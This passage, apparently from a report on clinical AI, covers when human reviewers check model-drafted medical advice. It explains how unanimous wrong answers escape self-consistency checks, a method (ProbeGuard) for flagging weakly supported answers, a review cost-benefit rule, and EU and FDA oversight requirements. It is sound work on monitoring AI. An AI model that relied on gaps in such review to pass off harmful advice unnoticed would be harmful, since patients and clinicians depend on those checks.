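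Systems commonly measure confidence by putting the same question to a model several times and accepting the answer if it doesn't change. This check can miss a mistake if the model repeats it every time. For example, a model that has learned that doxycycline treats Lyme disease may wrongly recommend it in all eight of its attempts, without accounting for the patient's pregnancy.

Wang and colleagues measured how often a model is wrong even when it gives the same answer every time. They used a system that asks a small model each question eight times and, if the answers differ, searches medical texts and tries again. On MedQA, the model's first eight answers were the same for 746 questions, and it got 100 of those questions (13.4%) wrong. On a harder, expert-level test, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

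Their October 2026 method, ProbeGuard, looks for signs that a unanimous answer has weak support. It works in three steps:

1. It compares the conclusions of the eight written explanations. If the model knows why an answer is right, the explanations should support one another, while a shared mistake tends to come with a different justification each time.
2. It searches for evidence against the answer and asks the model eight more times with that evidence included. Wrong answers changed 14% to 26.5% of the time, and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%.
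3. It combines the two results into a score. Using questions with known answers, it sets a threshold meant to keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

With a limit of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9% of those wrong. At those rates, it would answer about 413 of the 746 questions and make 37 errors. The other 333 questions, with about 63 errors, would go to a doctor. The doctor would find a mistake in roughly one of every five answers, compared with one in seven or eight if the answers were picked at random. That is useful, but a much smaller increase than with the invented flag, which raised the share of harmful answers from 3% to 12%.

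More than a third of the unanimous errors would still go out without review. The method's guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and it counts a wrong enzyme and a fatal dose as one error each. The main tests used models with about 8 billion parameters, so leading models may be unanimously wrong much less often, but checking whether a model's answers agree would still miss any mistake it makes every time.

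A different model may catch some of these mistakes if it checks the answer before it is sent, as the Mayo Clinic's grader could. On NOHARM, plans revised by another company's model scored 2.6 points higher than plans revised by the model that wrote them. Whatever method a clinic uses to flag answers, someone should also read a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many harmful answers it misses.

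### Which answers need a person first

The arithmetic leads to a general rule. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is harmful, *c* the chance that a reviewer would catch it, and *H* the harm it would otherwise do. Review before release is worthwhile if

*p* × *c* × *H* > cost of review

where the cost includes the reviewer's time, the patient's wait and any good answers the reviewer spoils.

The harm from a wrong answer, *H*, is larger when the consequences are severe or irreversible. If *H* is large enough, a clinician should check the answer even when the probability of an error, *p*, is very small. This applies to advice about stopping a blood thinner or about back pain with numbness around the groin, where one mistake can paralyze or kill someone.

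Missing facts about the patient raise *p*. A reviewer can help here only by getting those facts, either from the patient's record or by calling the patient. A doctor who sees only the same incomplete message as the model may approve the same guess.

Disagreement among experts also raises *p*, but having a single reviewer check the answer helps less than it seems to. If doctors split 60/40 over a treatment, the reviewer's approval mostly shows which side that reviewer is on. The patient needs a clinician who will explain the disagreement and ask what matters to them, which a reviewer's approval of one option doesn't provide.

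*H* is lower when someone can still correct the answer later. Suppose reviewers would catch 21 dangerous prescriptions, but a pharmacist who checks every prescription would have caught 19 of them anyway. The review then prevents only 2 from reaching patients, whereas it would prevent all 21 if patients were going to act on the answers with no further check. So the same model can reasonably draft notes for a doctor to use next week but not send unreviewed dose changes to patients at home.

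Review can also harm patients by delaying advice. A person with crushing chest pain shouldn't wait for a doctor to approve the advice to call an ambulance. A clinic can send urgent advice immediately and hold only reassurance for review, such as telling someone with chest pain to rest at home. This will lead to some unnecessary emergency visits, but no one will die because urgent advice was waiting for approval.

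Many answers need no individual review. In their survey, Ye, Dineen and colleagues put general explanations, such as what an MRI is, at the lowest of four levels of autonomy because these explanations involve no advice about a particular patient. Mistakes in directions to a clinic or plain-language definitions are usually minor and easy to correct. Checking occasional samples of all these answers should be enough. At the highest level, where a model prepares orders for tests or drugs, the researchers expect a person to approve each order.

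Some clinicians want stricter rules. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, argues that a clinician should review and edit every drafted reply to a patient before it is sent, because the supporting studies have used public questions rather than working clinics. This is a sensible start, because a clinic with no data on its own error rates can't estimate *p*. It becomes harder to defend once the clinic has thousands of reviewed replies and knows which kinds are almost never wrong. Wu and colleagues consider it neither scalable nor mentally sustainable to review large volumes of AI advice case by case.

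### What regulators ask for

European and American rules on human oversight do not specifically require a person to check every answer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Collaco and colleagues, this means the people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, recognize automation bias, monitor what the system does, and disregard or override its output. A hospital has to give them these abilities, but it could do so while reviewing only some of the answers.

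Whether the article applies depends on a system's intended use. Philipp and colleagues note that clinical AI may count as high-risk under the Act and may also fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires sufficient clinical evidence. A high score on a licensing exam would be weak clinical evidence.

In the United States, principles that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shares with international regulators emphasize testing how the human and the AI perform together, and monitoring that performance over the product's life. These are principles of good practice, not a rule about who must approve which answer. Joint performance is the right thing to measure because the randomized study found that a qualified doctor using a strong model can do worse than the model alone, which separate tests of each would not have revealed.

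A hospital could record a clinician's approval on every reply and still not know whether its reviewers catch 70% of harmful answers or 20%. It could find out by adding drafts with known errors to the review queue, including some that omit a necessary warning, and making sure none of these drafts reaches a patient.
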